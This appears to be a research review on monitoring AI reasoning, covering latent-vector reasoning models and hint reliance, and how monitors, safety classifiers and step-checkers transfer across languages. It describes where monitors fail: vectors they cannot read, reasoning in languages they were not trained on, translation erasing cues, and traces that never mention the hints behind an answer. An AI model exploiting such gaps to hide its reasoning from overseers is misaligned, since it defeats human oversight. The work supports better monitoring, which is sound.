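When a model reasons in internal vectors, a text monitor can read only the question and the answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared four small models built on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One answered directly, one wrote out its steps, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in vectors. The prompts included a hint that gave the correct answer, and a model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. Some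 of the models hardly used the hints at first, so Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned all four to use them.

They also translated the vectors into text for the monitors. The main method, the logit lens, converts each vector into the words it most strongly suggests. SIM-CoT has a second translator, a decoder trained to turn each vector into a written step. Each pair of AUCs in the table gives a monitor's score on the dataset it was trained for, then on a new dataset of the same kind. The prompted monitor, Qwen3-14B, had no such training.

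| Generator | Monitor | Mathematics | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Trained, text | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Probe | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Words | Prompted | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| Words | Trained, text | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Words | Probe | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| CODI | Trained, no translation | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.64 |
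| CODI | Trained, logit lens | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Trained, no translation | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Trained, logit lens | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Trained, decoder | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.53 |

On mathematics, translating the vectors with the logit lens raised the trained monitor's AUC from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 for written reasoning. The translations often contained numbers from the calculation, so a text monitor could recover useful information from the vectors. On everyday questions, translation didn't help. The logit lens mostly produced unreadable fragments, and every step from SIM-CoT's decoder began with "People". Yet the probe on CODI still scored 0.91 on these questions, so the model's activations contained information that the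 translated text lacked.

Written reasoning helped on mathematics mainly because it exposed contradictions. The answer conflicted with the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. On everyday questions, the model could usually write something that supported the hinted answer, and the rates were 26% and 7%. A monitor that never sees the final answer, such as OwlSight, couldn't use this signal.

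The high scores for the model that didn't reason suggest a problem with the test. By the end of fine-tuning, the models gave the hinted answer more than 90% of the time, so the label was nearly equivalent to "would have been wrong without the hint". A monitor could therefore score well by recognising which questions were hard for the model, without detecting the hint's influence.

On a new mathematics dataset, trained monitors' scores fell by 0.06 to 0.10 when they read translated vectors, compared with 0.03 when they read written steps. On everyday questions, scores for CODI and SIM-CoT fell sharply with or without translation, so translation can't be the main cause. Ferreira and colleagues always changed the questions but kept the same generator, and they fitted a separate monitor to each kind of text. A direct test of transfer would run the monitor fitted to written steps, unchanged, on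 the translated vectors.

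## Studies of reasoning in languages other than English

Changing a trace's language replaces nearly every word but can leave the argument intact, so it is a severe test of a monitor that relies on wording. For example, a TF-IDF classifier trained on English traces to detect mistakes might start from a constant of −1, add 1.2 for "wait" and 0.4 for "check", and give the other words in this example no weight. The line "Wait, let me check that" then scores 0.6, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.65. In Chinese, the line is "等等,让我检查一下". None of these characters are in the classifier's vocabulary, so the score stays at −1, which converts to a probability of 0.27.

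Every other Chinese trace gets almost the same score, because only digits, formulas and the odd English term can move it. With a threshold of 0.5 the classifier passes everything, so its G-mean² is 0. Its AUC is about 0.5, so a new threshold wouldn't help. (Nor would simply translating the word list. 等等 also means "and so on", so the classifier would react to any trace that trails off after a few examples.)

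A monitor built on a multilingual language model has a better chance of working across languages. Such models tend to give sentences with the same meaning similar internal vectors whatever their language, so a final layer fitted to English traces may give an English line and its translation similar scores. How similar probably depends on how much text in the other language the model was trained on.

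### When models leave English

Many models reason in English even when the question is in another language, so a monitor may receive fewer non-English traces than the users' languages suggest. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models multiple-choice questions in 15 languages and tried two ways of getting them to reason in the language of the question. They either added an instruction to the prompt, such as "Please always think in German" written in German, or wrote the first words of the trace for the model in that language. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

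| Language of question | Sentences in that language, instruction | Accuracy, instruction | Sentences in that language, trace begun for it | Accuracy, trace begun for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 77% | 96% | 71% |
| Chinese | 67% | 71% | 90% | 70% |
| German | 1% | 74% | 89% | 64% |
| Swahili | 2% | 48% | 96% | 24% |
| Yoruba | 7% | 42% | 91% | 20% |

Writing the start of the model's reasoning trace lowered its accuracy by six points even in English, where the language didn't change, so the method may explain some of the loss in other languages. It can't explain much of the drop in Swahili and Yoruba, where accuracy halved.

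The instruction's effect is hard to predict. Qwen3-14B did not follow it in German but mostly did in Arabic, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 87% of its sentences in German when asked for German but only 5% in French when asked for French. A developer would have to check which language each model uses for each group of users.

Forcing a model to reason in the language of the question instead of English reduces accuracy more on harder problems. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled models in nine languages on AIME mathematics problems. When the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned in the question's language, its accuracy fell by 28.8% on average, and in all nine languages it did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model reasoning in English.

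The types of mistakes also changed with the language of reasoning. Barua and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Failures to produce proper output, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of errors when the model reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the question. Faulty reasoning steps fell from 47.6% of errors to 34.4%. An error monitor trained on the English traces would have seen hardly any output failures.

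Some developers train models to stay in the user's language. The method in *Think Natively* (2025) deducts a point whenever the trace or the answer is in a different language from the question, and uses an English trace to guide the reasoning. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) is a case study of a model that sometimes reverted to English despite being trained to reason in Japanese. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes similar training for Greek. A monitor fitted to a model's traces before such training could receive traces in a new language afterwards, even though the model's name and base are the same.

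### Differences that survive translation

A Chinese trace translated into English differs from the trace the model would have written in English. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, compared QwQ-32B's reasoning in English with its reasoning in the language of the question on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems available in many languages. They used GPT-4o-mini to count four kinds of step: setting sub-goals, verifying, backtracking and working backwards from the goal. All four were more frequent when the model reasoned in English. In the other languages, the model still set sub-goals and verified fairly often, but it backtracked and worked backwards less.

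GPT-4o-mini may simply be worse at spotting backtracking in Telugu than in English. Saji and colleagues compared its labels with people's, but such a check doesn't rule out a bias in one language. If the difference is real, a monitor that counts moves would need different thresholds for different languages even with a perfect translator. (The ReasonOps program couldn't count them at all without one, because it recognises its seven moves by English openings.)

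The content and order of reasoning steps also differ between languages. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions from three benchmarks in seven languages and compared explanations in different languages only where both answers were right. They measured how well the steps of the two explanations matched, on a scale where unrelated sentences score about 0 and translations about 1. The averages for each model and benchmark ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Agreement on the order of the steps ranged from 0.31 to 0.47, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

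A model's explanations also vary within one language, so Sun and colleagues paraphrased the questions in English as well. In every case they tested, two English explanations matched each other better than an English explanation matched its counterpart in another language. The step-by-step explanations came from the models' visible replies, and private reasoning may behave differently.

A model that reasons in English about a question in another language can mistranslate the question. Saji and colleagues estimated that translation errors caused 77% of QwQ-32B's wrong answers on MGSM in low-resource languages (those with little text to train on) and 30% in high-resource ones. For example, if a Telugu question says "three times as many" and the trace begins, "So she has three more," every later step may still be correct. A monitor that can't read Telugu can't find the error, even though the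 whole trace is in English.

### Is a switch of language an alarm?

The legibility measure of Emmons and colleagues treats any switch to another language as a complete failure, because they assume that the reader wrote the prompt and reads only its language. In their example, a user asks in English for the hypotenuse of a right triangle, and the model works it out correctly and completely in German. The trace scores 0 out of 4 for legibility but 4 for coverage, because it contains all the necessary reasoning. Gibberish scores 0 on both, so the two scores together can distinguish it from reasoning in a foreign language.

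Emmons and colleagues chose the strict rule because an unexpected language switch is an anomaly that a monitor should flag. Switches were rare on their benchmarks. Of the five models they tested, only DeepSeek-R1 changed language, occasionally writing in Chinese, and its average legibility was still above 99%. Flagging a switch is also useful because a monitor that nobody has tested on Chinese traces shouldn't be relied on to judge them. Those traces should go to a monitor or a person that can read them.

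But the rule would be nearly useless for many users who don't write in English. Qwen3-14B answered German questions with traces that were 99% in other languages even when asked to use German, so almost every trace would score 0, harmless or not. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may fail when a model has a dominant reasoning language or when the task is translation, and they suggest that a later version could accept any high-resource language. A better rule might compare the language of a trace with the one the model normally uses for that kind of question.

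Training a model to avoid switching languages would improve its legibility score but could make automatic monitoring worse, because a monitor trained on English traces works better when the model reasons in English, whatever language the user speaks.

### Safety classifiers on English and Chinese prompts

*TRACE*, a benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues, comes closest to testing safety monitors directly. (This is a different TRACE from the method for scoring arguments.) It contains 5,000 reasoning traces with their prompts and answers. The traces come from two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and from a version of each edited to stop it refusing. Three larger models voted on whether each trace was safe. Wu and colleagues then ran 18 guardrail models, classifiers that judge whether text is safe, and split the results first by the language of the prompt and then by the generator's model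 family. The table gives F1 for unsafe traces for five of the guardrail models.

| Guardrail model | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Qwen3 traces | Gemma 4 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 50.5 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 59.0 | 61.6 | 55.7 | 66.8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 56.1 | 69.5 | 62.7 | 53.1 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 81.0 | 87.4 | 83.5 | 80.9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 82.8 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 83.0 |

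All 18 classifiers scored higher with Chinese prompts, by six points on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are generally better at judging Chinese content, but the comparison can't support that conclusion. The Chinese prompts aren't translations of the English ones, and the paper doesn't report which language the traces are in. The share of unsafe traces, which affects F1, may also differ between the two sets. For a classifier that flags 80% of unsafe traces and 20% of safe ones, a rise in that share from 40% to 60% would be enough to explain the average gap.

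The same objection doesn't invalidate the comparison between generators. A higher share of unsafe traces would push every classifier's F1 in the same direction, but WildGuard's rose 11 points on Gemma's traces and ShieldGemma's fell almost 10. At least one of them must therefore have become more or less reliable when the generator changed, though the cause could be what the traces contained rather than how they were written. ShieldGemma was built on an earlier Gemma model, but this evidently didn't help it.

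Other multilingual tests of safety classifiers cover prompts or answers, so they are not evidence about reasoning traces. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guards that read an agent's thoughts and actions as well as the user's request, but they translated only the request. Small and purpose-built guards changed some of their verdicts, while the strongest general models changed hardly any.

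### Step-checkers trained only in English

Process reward models, which score solutions step by step, provide better evidence that monitoring skills can transfer across languages. In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built theirs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They trained some on English data only, some on a translation of that data into one other language, and some on seven languages together. Three generators then wrote 64 solutions to each MATH500 math problem, and each process reward model picked the solution with the highest average score. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

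| Generator | Seven training languages: trained on the test language | Same: trained on English only | Same: trained on all seven | Four new languages: trained on English only | Same: trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-math | 43.3 | 43.6 | 44.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 41.9 | 43.7 |

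(The averages for new languages come from the paper's scores for Bengali, Japanese, Telugu and Thai. The average it prints for MetaMath-Mistral-7B doesn't match those scores.)

Unlike most transfer studies, this one includes the right baseline, a monitor trained on the test language. A monitor trained only on English scored within a point of it. Training on seven languages added at most 1.2 points on languages in the training data and 1.8 on new ones. English examples of good and bad steps seem to have been almost enough training for a base model that was already multilingual.

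A safety monitor might not transfer as well, for two reasons. First, picking the best of 64 solutions involves no threshold, so a process reward model that scored all Thai solutions lower than English ones would do just as well on this test. A monitor with a fixed threshold would start missing errors or raising false alarms if its scores shifted in this way. Second, the generators had learned mostly from English and may have answered some non-English questions in English or mainly in formulas, which would have made the test easier than it appears.

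### Translating before monitoring

A developer with a good English monitor could translate non-English traces into English before monitoring them. No published study appears to have measured a monitor's accuracy on the same traces before and after translation. Mohammad and colleagues found that translation seldom reversed their detectors' classifications, but this doesn't show that the classifications were correct.

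In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B a school mathematics problem with a finished reasoning trace in Swahili or Telugu and had it answer immediately. It usually did better when Google Translate had first translated the trace into English. The model evidently uses English traces better, so a monitor built on a similar model might too. But translation can't repair bad reasoning. In the same experiment, without translation, accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% with traces from Telugu, while accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87% with traces from Chinese.

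Translation could also remove evidence. A translator that aims for fluent English may omit hesitations, or render 等等 as "and so on" where the model meant "wait". A fair test would score an English monitor on the original traces and on their translations, and compare both results with those of a monitor refitted to the original language.

### Does the trace matter more in some languages?

Even a monitor that reads Yoruba perfectly needs traces that influence the model's answer. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested for this influence in eight languages on the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions, using four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they replaced a single word of the trace with its opposite and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell.

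On knowledge questions, such as those about medicine and world religions, the models depended more on their traces in languages with less training text. The changed word affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Resck and colleagues explain that a model that can recall a fact in English ignores the mistake, but in Yoruba it has to follow its own reasoning. They found no such trend in mathematics and logic, where the model must work out the answer in any language.

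Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of reasoning traces on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then gave the wrong number as its answer 12% of the time in English and 40–61% of the time in the other ten languages. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B did so more often in English (24%) than in Chinese (7%), and the two Qwen3 models seldom did so in any language.

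Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in low-resource languages, where researchers have tested it least. But they didn't run a monitor, and a monitor is likely to read those languages worst. Only 35% of the models' responses in Yoruba were usable, compared with 97% in English, so the Yoruba results describe an unusual subset. A model's answer can also depend on a trace that doesn't reveal why the model reasoned as it did. Resck and colleagues cite a multilingual study by Onyame and colleagues in which almost no traces mentioned the misleading hints in the prompt.
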